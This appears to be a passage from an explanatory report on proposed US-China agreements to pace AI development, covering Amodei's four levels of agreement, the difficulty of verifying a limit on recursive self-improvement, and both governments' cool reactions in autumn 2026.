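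Verifying an agreement is the harder problem. Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, and compares a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can be used to count missiles but not to measure how fast a model is improving. A data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Verification also limited the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground explosions because other countries couldn't reliably detect them.

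Neither government showed much enthusiasm for pacing in the autumn of 2026. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump opposed a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to "curb" China's AI development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". CNAS predicted that a meeting between Trump and Xi would disappoint the AI executives who had asked for coordinated pacing, and argued that any agreement would need verification rather than trust.

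The lowest of Amodei's four levels looks the most achievable. A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons wouldn't require either country to slow down or reveal how far ahead it is, and each would be safer if the other kept to it.
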